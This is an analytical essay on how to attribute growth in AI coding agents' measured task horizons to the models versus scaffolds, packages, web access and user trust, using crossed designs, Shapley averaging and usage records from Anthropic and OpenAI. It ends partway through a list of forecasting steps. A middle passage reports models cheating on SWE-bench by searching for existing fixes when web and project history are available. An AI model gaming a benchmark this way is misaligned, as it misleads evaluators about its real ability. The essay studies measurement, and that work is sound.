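Claude Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode at launch with 56%, according to The Decoder. The same model solved nothing on ProgramBench, although both benchmarks withhold libraries and the web. The benchmarks use different programs, but they also differ in budget and feedback. Opus 4.7's average ProgramBench run cost $3.81, while one of the largest MirrorCode tasks cost $2,600 and took 19 days. Time limits rarely stopped agents on ProgramBench, and they submitted their work voluntarily in 98% of runs. Without test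 results, they may not have known that their programs still had errors.

It is hard to say how long these tasks would take a person. Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The upper estimate is 8.5 times the lower, or about three doublings in task length. The best versions of gotree also failed one of 2,001 tests, so they do not strictly count as solutions. Yang and colleagues did not time people on ProgramBench either, and only guess that an average task could take days, weeks or months.

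### Code the model remembers

Both benchmarks use public programs that were probably in the models' training data. Evaluators can't remove what a model has memorized without changing the model, but they can make direct copying harder by asking for the program in a different programming language.

When Yang and colleagues did this, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored noticeably lower, the three GPT models improved by 4.2% each, and the other models hardly changed. These results may be partly because the rule pushed models toward Python, which they used in 51% of runs instead of 36%. Yang and colleagues conclude on the home page that scores do not depend much on remembered source code. The test is weaker evidence for this than they suggest, because a model can remember a program's design and express it in another language.

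Epoch AI usually asks agents to rebuild each MirrorCode program in both Go and Ada, which has much less public code. It also keeps three programs private and screens the others for signs that models have memorized them. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did. Epoch AI therefore doubts that memorization dominates the results, but cannot rule out that it helps.

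Memory matters when measuring the growth of autonomy because newer models may have seen more code, including libraries that did not exist when developers trained the older ones. If a newer model writes such a library from memory, a test without packages will count all of that work as the model's own.

### Agents that install their own packages

Many evaluators avoid installation problems by setting up the machine in advance. In a study of work on real open-source projects, METR (2025) gave agents a working environment so they could start immediately, as the projects' maintainers would. This makes the comparison with maintainers fair, but it leaves out the setup that someone new to a project has to do.

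Setting up an environment in which code will run can be difficult. When Yang and colleagues used agents to prepare the ProgramBench tasks, compiling the original program typically took the most resources, and agents sometimes had to find and install missing libraries first. The researchers cite three projects on this kind of work. SUPER tests whether agents can set up and run code from research projects, EnvBench tests the setup of programming environments, and Repo2Run automatically builds environments in which a project's code will run.

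Including installation in a test can change the measured growth. Suppose an older model completes a one-hour task 50% of the time in a ready environment, and a newer one 80% of the time. By the earlier formula, h = t × p / (1 − p), their horizons are one hour and four hours. Now suppose they must also install the packages, which the older model manages 40% of the time and the newer one 95%. Their overall success rates fall to 20% and 76%, and their horizons to 15 minutes and about 3.2 hours. The newer model's horizon is now nearly 13 times the older one's instead of four times. Both figures are valid, but a trend that switches from one kind of test to the other would mix a change in the task with progress in the models.

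### What the open web adds for newer models

Evaluators can also allow package downloads but block the rest of the web. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes the Cursor experiment that did this and also removed each project's history. The table shows success rates on SWE-bench Multilingual for three successive Claude models at their highest reasoning setting.

| Model | Standard set-up | Approved package registries only |
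|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8, the score rose by 14.8 points in the standard set-up but by only 6.0 without access to the web and history. About 60% of the apparent progress therefore depended on that access. All three models had it in the standard set-up, but Opus 4.6 gained almost nothing from it.

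Cheating does not account for all of the missing 8.8 points, and the gap depends on the prompt. Jain saw more attempts to find existing fixes when the model was instructed to work without stopping. The gap also does not grow for every developer's models. At the same high reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 lost 3.8 points in the stricter set-up and GPT-5.5 lost 3.4.

### A compiler and a browser

Large public demonstrations are harder to interpret than benchmarks because each is a single project with its own mix of help. In February 2026, Anthropic published Nicholas Carlini's account of how a team of Claude agents, working in parallel, wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run.

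The agents had existing tests and a reference compiler to help them write a new compiler. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* adds that they worked with feedback from tests, which ProgramBench withholds. One check of the new compiler was whether Linux would run when compiled with it.

A reference compiler is useful even if none of its code ends up in the new one. If the same C program behaves differently when compiled with each, the new compiler probably has a bug. The agents can then shrink the program until they find the line that causes the difference. Someone writing a compiler for a new language has no reference compiler to compare it with, so success with C does not show that the agents could do that job equally well.

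When agents build a browser, existing code can end up inside the finished product. In January 2026, Wilson Lin of Cursor described the company's work on long-running coding agents, including a web browser written by many agents. People then disputed how much of the browser came from existing components. A browser has to interpret web pages, arrange text and images, run scripts and draw the result, and a library can do much of any of these jobs.

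Counting lines of code would not settle the dispute, because a project can contain a million new lines and still depend on a small library for the hardest part, or use dozens of libraries only for minor conveniences. A more informative account would list what each component does and whether the agents wrote it, copied it or called it. Cursor could also block one major component at a time and have the agents build the browser again, although repeating a project this large would be expensive.

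The two projects also differ from benchmark tasks in how they were chosen. According to ProgramBench's home page, results from a scaffold tuned for a few selected tasks can greatly overstate how well agents build software from scratch. A demonstration can show that a result is possible with the help provided, but not how often agents would succeed on similar projects.

### The case for leaving libraries in

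The people who wrote the original programs in ProgramBench could choose from thousands of libraries, and few employers would want a programmer to write everything from scratch. Choosing a suitable library, checking that it is reliable and connecting it to the rest of a program all take skill. A test that removes libraries does not measure this skill and may reward models for work that is rarely needed.

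Jain accepts that broad access is part of the task in some tests, as long as evaluators make clear what they are measuring. Hu and colleagues used one such test, GitTaskBench, which has 54 tasks in Python.

This argument is convincing for measuring what agents can deliver, but less so for measuring how fast models improve. If a new library makes a job ten times shorter, the agent deserves credit for choosing it but not for the code inside it. An older model might have made the same choice if the library had existed. Researchers can therefore study the trend by giving old and new models the same libraries, without having to remove every library.

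### Freezing the package index

A package index lists the packages and versions that a registry offers. Researchers could set up a copy that offers only versions released before a certain date, then run an older and a newer model with both the frozen packages and the current ones. The tasks, scaffold, token budget and machine would stay the same, and the rest of the web would be blocked. In an invented example, the older model dates from January 2024 and the newer one from January 2026:

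| Model | Packages of January 2024 | Packages of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 30 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Newer | 4 hours | 8 hours |

An ordinary chart would compare the older and newer models, each using the packages of its own day. The horizon would grow from 30 minutes to 8 hours in two years, which is four doublings, or one every six months. With frozen packages, it would grow from 30 minutes to 4 hours, which is three doublings, or one every eight months. If the two rates came out nearly the same, better packages could not explain much of the trend.

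Cursor's experiment, like this one, compared successive models under two levels of access. But it left approved package registries open and did not vary package versions, so it cannot show how much newer packages add.

The frozen comparison would be hard to run fairly because each model is trained on code written for the packages of its own time. For example, pandas, a Python library for working with tables, removed its `append` function for tables in 2023. A model trained on the old version may call the missing function on a current machine, while a newer model may call functions that the frozen version does not have yet. In the example, frozen packages would lower the newer model's 4 hours and make progress look slower than it is, while current packages would lower the older model's 40 minutes and make progress look faster. Researchers could put the documentation for the installed versions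 on each machine, count the failures caused by outdated or unavailable functions, and repeat the test with several freeze dates.

Old packages also stop installing. They may need an old version of Python, a compiler that no longer runs, or another package that has disappeared from the registry. Researchers can avoid some of this by saving complete machine images while everything still works. Before testing any model, they should confirm that a known correct solution still passes on the saved image.

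The freeze has to cover all the software on the machine. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a program for processing JSON, on a machine that had a newer version installed. The agent couldn't reproduce the bug in that version, so it inferred that someone had already fixed it and started looking for the fix instead of writing one.

Even a complete freeze would not affect what models remember from training. A model trained in 2026 may have read the source code of a 2025 library and be able to rewrite the part it needs on a machine frozen in 2024. That would count as model progress, although the idea came from the library. Limiting the experiment to tasks that do not benefit from libraries released after the freeze would reduce this problem, but it would also exclude the tasks on which those libraries help most.

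## Dividing the growth between model and tools

The frozen-package experiment produces four horizons, one for each pairing of an older or newer model with older or newer packages. An ordinary chart uses only two. The other two let researchers divide the growth between the model and the packages.

### Four cells and two orders

| | Plain tools | Elaborate tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | A | B |
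| New model | C | D |

Here, "tools" means whatever the researcher varies around the model, such as the scaffold or the libraries. The total growth is D − A. The model effect, C − A, is what the new model adds with plain tools, and the tool effect, B − A, is what elaborate tools add to the old model. These two effects rarely sum to the total, and the remainder, D − B − C + A, is the interaction. It is positive if elaborate tools help the new model more than the old one, and negative if they help it less.

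Because of the interaction, the division depends on which factor changes first. If the model changes first (A to C to D), its share is C − A and the tools' share is D − C. If the tools change first (A to B to D), their share is B − A and the model's share is D − B. The share of whichever factor changes second includes the whole interaction. Models and tools improved at the same time, so there is no historical order to follow.

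The usual compromise is to average the two orders. This is the simplest case of the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Each member receives what they add on average, over every order in which the group could have assembled. With two factors, this gives

model's part = (C − A) + interaction / 2

tools' part = (B − A) + interaction / 2

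The two parts always sum to the total growth, but splitting the interaction equally between them is a convention. If performance is a property of the model and scaffold together, as *From Question Answering to Task Completion* argues, no experiment could show that each should get half.

### Two Claude models on SWE-bench Verified

Hu and colleagues took scores from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified for the same models in different scaffolds. Four of them form a crossed design:

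| | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 62.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | 69.0% |

SWE-agent is the more elaborate scaffold, with its own interface for viewing and editing files. The score grows by 16.2 points from the first cell to the last.

| Changed first | Model adds | Scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 12.1 | 4.1 |
| Scaffold | 6.6 | 9.6 |
| Average of both orders | 9.4 (58%) | 6.8 (42%) |

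The interaction is −5.5 points, because SWE-agent helped the stronger model less than half as much as the weaker one.

Unlike their average, the two orders each answer a practical question. If everyone had stayed with mini-SWE-agent, the newer model would have added 12.1 points, or 75% of the growth. If users of Claude 4 Sonnet gave up SWE-agent, they would lose 4.1 points, the other 25%. No experiment produces the averages of 9.4 and 6.8 points, so it makes sense to publish the results of both orders beside them.

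### Points or log-odds

A four-point gain is a larger improvement at 95% than at 55%, because fewer failures remain. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), account for this. The four scores become 0.11, 0.51, 0.62 and 0.80. The same averaging attributes 0.40 of the total 0.69 to the model, or 58%, and 0.29 to the scaffold, or 42%. The shares hardly change because all four scores lie between 50% and 70%, where log-odds rise almost in a straight line with the percentage.

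Percentage points and log-odds divide the growth differently when scores are close to 100%. Suppose a scaffold leaves an old model's score at 50% but raises a new model's from 90% to 98%. Averaged over the two models, the scaffold adds 4 of the 48 points gained, or 8%. In log-odds its share is 22%, because going from 90% to 98% counts for as much as going from 50% to 84%. Scores on this benchmark have since reached that range. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent.

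Log-odds also connect benchmark scores to time horizons. Rearranging the success curve from the first section gives

log-odds of success = b(log h − log t)

For tasks of the same length, a difference in log-odds is therefore b times the difference in log h. If the curve is equally steep in all four cells, dividing the change in log-odds between model and tools gives the same shares as dividing the growth of the horizon.

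### How much the example can bear

The four scores come from a leaderboard, not a controlled run. According to the benchmark's leaderboard page, the entries range from simple loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. *SWE-smith* (2025), which presents a training dataset for coding agents, reports 58.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent on a single attempt. The 62.4% entry may have included a review step. For the newer model, *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (Johnson and Helm, 2026) also lists a different official score in SWE-agent, 66.6% rather than 69.0%.

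Replacing only the 69.0% changes the scaffold's share from 42% to 41%. Replacing both figures cuts it to 26%.

The scaffold's share also depends on which elaborate scaffold is used. For the same two models, Hu and colleagues list OpenHands at 66.4% and 70.4%, and an entry called "Tools" at 63.2% and 72.4%. The scaffold's share is 54% with OpenHands in place of SWE-agent, and 46% with "Tools". Because the share varies this much between mature scaffolds, even with the same models and benchmark, quoting it to the nearest percent is far too precise.

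A more basic problem is that the 42% doesn't measure how much scaffolds improved in the roughly three months between the two models' releases. The scaffolds differ in how elaborate they are, and the more elaborate one, SWE-agent, is older. An evaluator who tested the older model in SWE-agent and the newer model in the newer, plainer scaffold would have reported growth of 2.5 points, from 62.4% to 64.9%. The averaged model effect would still be 9.4 points, but the scaffold's contribution would be −6.8 points.

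The example also covers only software repair. Given Hu and colleagues' results on more open-ended work, the interaction could easily have the opposite sign on another benchmark.

### Shares above 100%

Percentages break down altogether when a scaffold helps one model and hurts the other. *Beyond Outcomes* (2026) reports scores for two Claude models in SWE-agent and in Agentless, which takes a model through a fixed pipeline instead of letting it choose its next action:

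| | Agentless | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 42.4% | 24.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 44.6% | 45.8% |

The score rises by only 3.4 points from the first cell to the last. Averaging over the two orders attributes 11.6 points to the model and −8.2 to the scaffold, or 341% and −241% of the growth. These percentages are correct but useless to a reader. The table is more informative because it shows that the older model did far better in the fixed pipeline, while the newer one could manage without it. Reporting the parts in points, or in doublings for a time horizon, avoids dividing by a small total.

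With more models and scaffolds, researchers can instead divide the variance of the scores with the formula given earlier for crossed designs. *Finding the Right Fit* ran each of five current models in four scaffolds. In its Terminal-Bench 4 scores, differences between models account for 88% of the variance, differences between scaffolds for 2%, and the interaction, which here includes random error, for 10%.

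The scaffold can matter a good deal to a particular model, even though its share is only 2%. Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points lower with the PI scaffold than with OpenHands, while GPT-6 Astra scored 11 points higher, and such changes largely cancel in the scaffolds' averages. These shares describe the spread among models available at one time, not growth. If the models were closer in ability, the scaffolds and the interaction between model and scaffold would account for larger shares.

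### The time-leap experiment

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) used this design in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* to test whether two decades of progress in solving logic problems came from better programs or faster computers. A SAT solver is a program that looks for true or false values for a logical formula's variables that make the whole formula true. Fichte and colleagues ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, each on a 1999 Pentium III and on a 2019 server, with 15 minutes per problem. The table shows, for each group, how many of 200 problems at least one solver solved.

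| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers | 124 | 198 |

Hardware and software each add 37 problems if they change first and 74 if they change second. Averaging the two orders credits each with half of the total growth of 111. Because the two middle cells are equal, the split would be even on any other scale too. The interaction is +37, so a third of the growth appeared only when both were new. The even split does not show that hardware and software reinforced each other, whereas the two factors in the Claude example partly replaced each other.

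The split depends on how one summarizes a group of solvers. If one uses the average solver instead of the best result on each problem, the software's share is 55%.

Several of the difficulties also apply to agents. MapleSat19 solved 195 problems on the new computer, more than any other solver, but only 77 on the old one, where Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that heavy tuning for modern hardware was part of the reason. A model trained in modern scaffolds may be at a similar disadvantage in an old one, which would lower cell C and make the model's own contribution look too small.

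Fichte and colleagues also had to choose suitable problems. A collection from the early 1990s was too easy for modern solvers, and some recent problems were too large for the old computer, so they used a set in between. Agent researchers need the same kind of compromise, since they can't measure what tools add if the old model fails every task or the new one passes every task.

The "old" cells were also partly modern. Fichte and colleagues put a modern operating system on the 1999 computer and used modern compilers, so improvements in those do not count towards either side.

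### Time horizons and a third factor

A set-up multiplies a horizon, so researchers should divide growth in horizons on a logarithmic scale, with doublings as a convenient unit. In the invented package example, the horizon doubles four times in total. If the model changes first, it accounts for 3.0 doublings (from 30 minutes to 4 hours). If it changes second, it accounts for 3.6 (from 40 minutes to 8 hours). The average is 3.3 doublings, or 82% of the growth, and newer packages account for the other 0.7.

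Adding the scaffold as a third factor takes eight cells. The table extends the example with a more elaborate scaffold:

| | Plain scaffold, old packages | Plain scaffold, new packages | Elaborate scaffold, old packages | Elaborate scaffold, new packages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 min | 40 min | 45 min | 60 min |
| Newer model | 4 h | 8 h | 6 h | 16 h |

Growth from 30 minutes to 16 hours is five doublings. The model, scaffold and packages can be changed in six orders. New packages add 0.4 doublings in the two orders where they come first, and 1.4 in the two where they come last, because the newer model and the elaborate scaffold are already in place. In the other two orders, they come second and add 1.0 after the model or 0.4 after the scaffold. The average over all six orders is 0.85 doublings, or 17% of the growth. The same calculation gives 0.72 doublings (14%) for the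 scaffold and 3.43 (69%) for the model.

The averages depend partly on how finely researchers divide the factors. Suppose, as an extreme case, that nothing improves until the new model, scaffold and packages are all in place. If the scaffold and packages count as a single factor, "tools", that factor gets half of the growth. If they count separately, each of the three factors gets a third, so tools get two-thirds in total, even though the agents are the same. In the table's milder example, counting tools as one factor would lower their combined share only from 31% to 30%. Researchers should fix the list of factors before they look at the results, so that nobody can pick the grouping that favors a conclusion.

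### Missing cells

For a long trend, some cells will be empty. A company may have withdrawn the old model, so nobody can run it in a new scaffold. The SAT researchers similarly lost a solver called BerkMin because the surviving program would not run on modern Linux. Other cells are empty because the combination does not work. GPT-2, for example, cannot request tools, so its horizon in a modern scaffold would be practically zero. Zero has no logarithm, so the growth from GPT-2 to a tool-using model cannot be meaningfully divided between model and tools.

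Changing how a scaffold reads requests can make some of these combinations work. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent finds the command in the model's ordinary text, while version 2 requires the formal tool requests that newer models were trained to make. A model without that training might still run in version 1. But according to the benchmark's leaderboard page, results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable, so a researcher should run at least one newer model in both.

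Filling an empty cell by assuming that the effects of model and scaffold add sets their interaction to zero, but the interaction can't be measured without the missing score. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score in SWE-agent were missing, this assumption would put it at 52.8 + 69.0 − 64.9, or 56.9%, instead of the actual 62.4%. The scaffold's share of the growth would then fall from 42% to 25%.

If nobody has run Claude Opus 5 in SWE-agent, it is safer to calculate a limit on the scaffold's share than to guess the missing score. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% in mini-SWE-agent, so switching to SWE-agent can add at most 3 points. SWE-agent added 9.6 points to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score, so its average gain across the two models is at most 6.3 points. Total growth would be 47.2 points if SWE-agent added the full 3, making the scaffold's share at most 13%. The model's share is much larger than in the first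 example because the two models' scores are much further apart.

But the benchmark has flawed tasks, so some of that growth probably comes from memorized fixes, which this division counts as the model's. The limit also applies only when growth is measured in points, because log-odds have no maximum.

When the oldest and newest models have no usable scaffold in common, researchers can divide the growth in shorter steps. They compare each generation with the next in two scaffolds that both can use, then add up the model's and the tools' shares of the growth, measured in doublings. Economists link price indexes in this way when the goods on sale change. Errors accumulate across the steps, but each step uses only combinations of model and scaffold that work. Researchers need the same overlap when a single series changes its scaffold partway. Epoch AI, for example, significantly upgraded its SWE-bench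 Verified scaffold in February 2026, so dividing growth across that date would require results for an older and a newer model in both versions.

### Resampling the tasks

All four cells are estimates, so the shares calculated from them also contain error, which a researcher can estimate by bootstrapping. The researcher randomly draws a new set of tasks of the same size as the original, with some tasks repeated and others left out. Each task's four results stay together because a hard task tends to be hard in every cell. The researcher then recalculates the shares and repeats the process several thousand times. The middle 95% of the values for each share form its 95% confidence interval. For time horizons, the researcher also refits the four curves in each repetition. Closely related tasks should be drawn or left out as a group.

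The data for this often exist. Johnson and Helm found that 107 of the 119 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard had complete public records, with a result for every task.

A rough calculation gives the sampling error in the Claude example. If two scaffolds disagree on 14% of tasks, as in the Shandong study, each scaffold difference on 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the two differences are independent, their average of 6.8 points has a 95% interval of about 4.5 to 9 points, so chance alone probably did not produce the scaffold effect. However, the interval does not account for differences in how the leaderboard entries were run, such as the extra review step in one of them.

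Small suites are much noisier. On *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, HAL's page for a 50-task version of the benchmark, two runs of the same agent with Claude Opus 4.1 scored 54% and 68%. That 14-point gap is nearly as large as the whole growth in the Claude example.

Suppose total growth is 16 points and the interval for the tools' part runs from −1 to +5. Tools probably supplied less than half of the growth, but they may have supplied nearly a third. As with any non-significant difference, this result does not show that they contributed nothing. If the interval ran from −10 to +16, the researcher could not even say that tools probably supplied less than half.

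An interaction whose interval includes zero needs the same care. With 100 tasks instead of 500, the Claude example's interaction of −5.5 points would have an interval from about −16 to +5. The two orders would still produce estimates 5.5 points apart, and a researcher who dropped the interaction as "not significant" would have no evidence for choosing one over the other.

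## Reading growth from records of real use

A researcher can rerun an old model on the same benchmark tasks as a new one, but records of real use show each model only under the conditions when it was used. If a company's agents finish longer jobs than they did six months ago, the model has usually changed, but so have the product around it, the accounts and tools it can reach, how much users trust it and what they ask it to do. Some of these changes cause others. For example, a user who sees an agent finish a one-hour job may switch off the approval prompts and try a three-hour job.

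### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes millions of interactions with the company's agents. For Claude Code, it times each turn from when Claude starts working until Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, a rate of doubling about every four months. METR's horizons were growing at a similar pace, but they measure human working time, not the agent's running time. A faster model makes turns shorter, and so does a library that saves the agent an hour of coding.

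Turn length rose smoothly across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic reasons that it would have jumped sharply at each release if it depended only on the model's capability. The company suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the product, giving it more ambitious tasks, and benefiting from improvements to the product itself.

Smooth growth is mainly evidence against an immediate effect of the model alone. Better models could still have contributed a lot. Users may not switch models on release day, and those who do may need weeks to learn which jobs they can leave to the new one. A better model could then lengthen turns gradually, as users come to trust it.

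There is direct evidence that users' habits matter. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750. Some of the experienced users may have just found the setting they wanted all along. They also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

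After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this may be because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. New users can lower the 99.9th percentile of turn length even if nobody changes their behavior. Suppose experienced users account for 10% of turns, 1% of their turns last over 45 minutes, and nobody else's do. Then one turn in a thousand lasts over 45 minutes. If newcomers double the total number of turns, only one in two thousand does, and the 99.9th percentile falls below 45 minutes.

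The population kept changing after that. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with coding agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Definitions also differ between studies. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* counts a turn as everything between one human input and the next, so its turn lengths may not be comparable with Anthropic's.

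Results inside Anthropic are harder to explain by trust alone. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Greater trust could explain the fewer interventions, but probably not the higher success rate. However, employees could also have learned to write better requests, and the product was improving daily.

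Anthropic concludes that models can already handle more autonomy than users give them. If so, turns could keep getting longer for some time without any new model.

### The jobs OpenAI's researchers hand over

Success rates are closer to what a time horizon measures. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks from the company's own researchers. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

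In November, OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) added newer figures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention, which is in the first two rows below. The last two rows are rough estimates calculated from those shares by placing each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and drawing a success curve of the kind METR uses through the two points.

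| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied 50% horizon doubles about every five months, while the 80% horizon barely moves, because the October curve is less steep. The 80% figures are fragile because both groups of tasks have success rates far from 80%. If the October success rate for the longer tasks were 30% instead of 35%, a difference that could easily come from AI classifier error, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes.

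More than the model changed between March and October. OpenAI's September report describes growing computing resources and rapidly changing tools. By mid-August, the median researcher was using over $600 worth of tokens a day, up from modest use in January, and the heaviest-using tenth were using more than $7,000. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports bills of up to $23,000 a day for top researchers in November.

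The mix of tasks also changed. In January, researchers mainly used agents to write research and infrastructure code, but by August technical help and monitoring of training runs had grown notably. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of tasks that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 10% to 30% of the tasks, the average success rate would rise from 30% to 41% even if agents got no better at either kind. Grouping tasks by length does not prevent this, because the mix can change within a group.

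### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In-house success rates are much lower than one would expect from METR's chart. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data from OpenAI and Google with horizons based on METR's chart, all at 80% success. Most of these horizons are estimates converted from a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, rather than METR measurements. Naam also includes *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress. The table shows how many times longer each horizon is than the one in the companies' own data.

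| Horizon compared with in-house data | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| ECI estimate for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| ECI estimate for the best models on September 1 (26.7 hours) | 133 | 177 |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the last two ratios gives in-house horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal also reports 9 minutes for Google, but an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI, which would lower the ratio of 133 to 100.

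The ratios in the first row are the fairest test, because they compare results for the same model. The last row is about four times higher, mostly because it compares the companies' models with the strongest ones available. It also includes a figure of 26.7 hours, and METR called measurements above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier suite.

Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's in-house horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The rough calculation above supports this at 80% success, but at 50% the doubling time of five months is not very far from METR's 3.6 months. The size of the gap also depends on the success rate. If the best models' 50% horizon on METR's tasks is a 40-hour working week, it is about 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours.

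Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI is automating some components of the work. This finding is consistent with a large gap.

### Why agents do worse on real jobs

Missing tools are probably not the main reason for the gap. A general shortage of tools at OpenAI would have limited agents' work on monitoring as well as on serving code, but agents did well at monitoring. Serving code may still need test systems that agents cannot reach. Lack of access does sometimes hold agents back. In Anthropic's data, 12% of the occasions when Claude Code stopped by itself were requests for missing credentials or access.

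Missing context could explain much more. When users interrupted Claude Code, the most common reason (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections. People also take longer without context. METR's contractors, who were new to a project, took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. If OpenAI's estimates are for researchers who know the project, a task labeled as 12 minutes could take a contractor between one hour and 3.6 hours. Putting both horizons on the contractors' scale would shrink OpenAI's ratio from 33 to between 2 and 7. Much of the gap would then come from measuring human time differently for the two horizons. This is only a possibility, because METR's comparison covered only a handful of repairs and OpenAI does not specify how familiar its imagined person is with the project.

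The standard of success also differs. OpenAI's November figures count only tasks that agents completed without intervention, but people sometimes intervene when an agent isn't failing. In Anthropic's data, 19% of interruptions happened because users had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step themselves or had changed the requirements. Nobody can step in for these reasons on METR's tasks. On the other hand, OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably removed many of the hardest jobs to judge.

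Critics of Naam's comparison raised another difference: some real requests are impossible. This affects the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. Suppose 15% of requests are impossible at every length. To succeed at 80% overall, an agent must complete 94% of the possible ones. On the simple curve h / (h + t), success is 80% for tasks a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, and 94% for tasks a sixteenth as long. The measured 80% horizon would therefore be a quarter of its true length, while the 50% horizon would shrink by only 30%. If more than a fifth of requests were impossible, there would be no 80% horizon.

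Differences between kinds of tasks have the strongest direct evidence, because success ranged from 25% to 79% within one company. Newsroom America gives a reason to expect such differences. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily where a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and training is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. That cannot be the whole explanation, since serving code is also code and a program can test much of it.

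### Experiments that would separate the causes

A company could measure a tool's effect by releasing it in stages. Suppose it gives a PDF tool to a randomly chosen half of its users in June and to the rest in September, without changing the model. By August, the share of jobs finished without help has risen from 40% to 52% among users with the tool and from 40% to 45% among those without it. The tool therefore added 7 points, and the other 5 came from changes that affected both groups.

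This comparison assumes that the two groups would have changed equally without the tool, which random selection makes likely. If the early users were volunteers, they might have been improving faster anyway. The comparison also assumes that users still waiting for the tool do not benefit from it indirectly, for example through scripts their colleagues share. If people with the tool attempt harder jobs, their success rate may fall even though the tool helps. The company should therefore also compare the groups on jobs chosen before the release.

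Users who lose access to a tool may switch to a substitute. Something similar happened in August 2026, when OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but an increase for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Judged by total computing use alone, the restriction would have appeared to have almost no effect.

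To measure the model's effect, the company can freeze the product, permissions and connected tools, and randomly assign users to the old or the new model. Anthropic's records could not isolate this effect because Claude Code itself kept changing. The test assumes that the frozen product suits both models equally well. A one-day test mostly measures the model's immediate effect because users have had little time to adjust, while a three-month test also includes the effect of any trust users have gained because the new model works better. Telling users which model they have would add the effect of their expectations.

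A company can replay logged tasks with an older model instead of waiting for new data. It restores the files, tools and permissions as they were when the user made the request, then runs both models. Suppose OpenAI reran its two-to-four-hour tasks from October with the March model and October's tools, and the success rate was 35%. The model would then account for 11 of the 23 points gained since March, and changes in tools, budgets and tasks would account for the other 12. Replaying the March tasks with the October model could give a different split, for the same reason as in a crossed design.

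A replay requires the company to restore the original conditions, including any websites or databases the agent used, and to stop the agent from sending a real email twice. Reproducing the user's part is harder, because the log contains no reply if the old model asks a different question or makes a different mistake. Researchers can allow no replies, which works for tasks whose first request was complete, or have another model play the user, which works if that model gives the same help at the same moments as the real user would have. The tasks also put the old model at a disadvantage, because people in October picked jobs they thought the October model could do.

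## Correcting a forecast

A chart of past horizons extends in a straight line only if everything that lifted it keeps improving at the same rate. If better tools supplied part of the growth and then stop improving, later points will fall below the line. A forecaster can allow for this in five steps:

1. Name the quantity. The best horizon on METR's tasks next year depends on the scaffolds METR will use. The share of a company's four-hour jobs that agents will finish alone depends on what the company installs.
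2. Find out which tools stayed the same throughout the past data.
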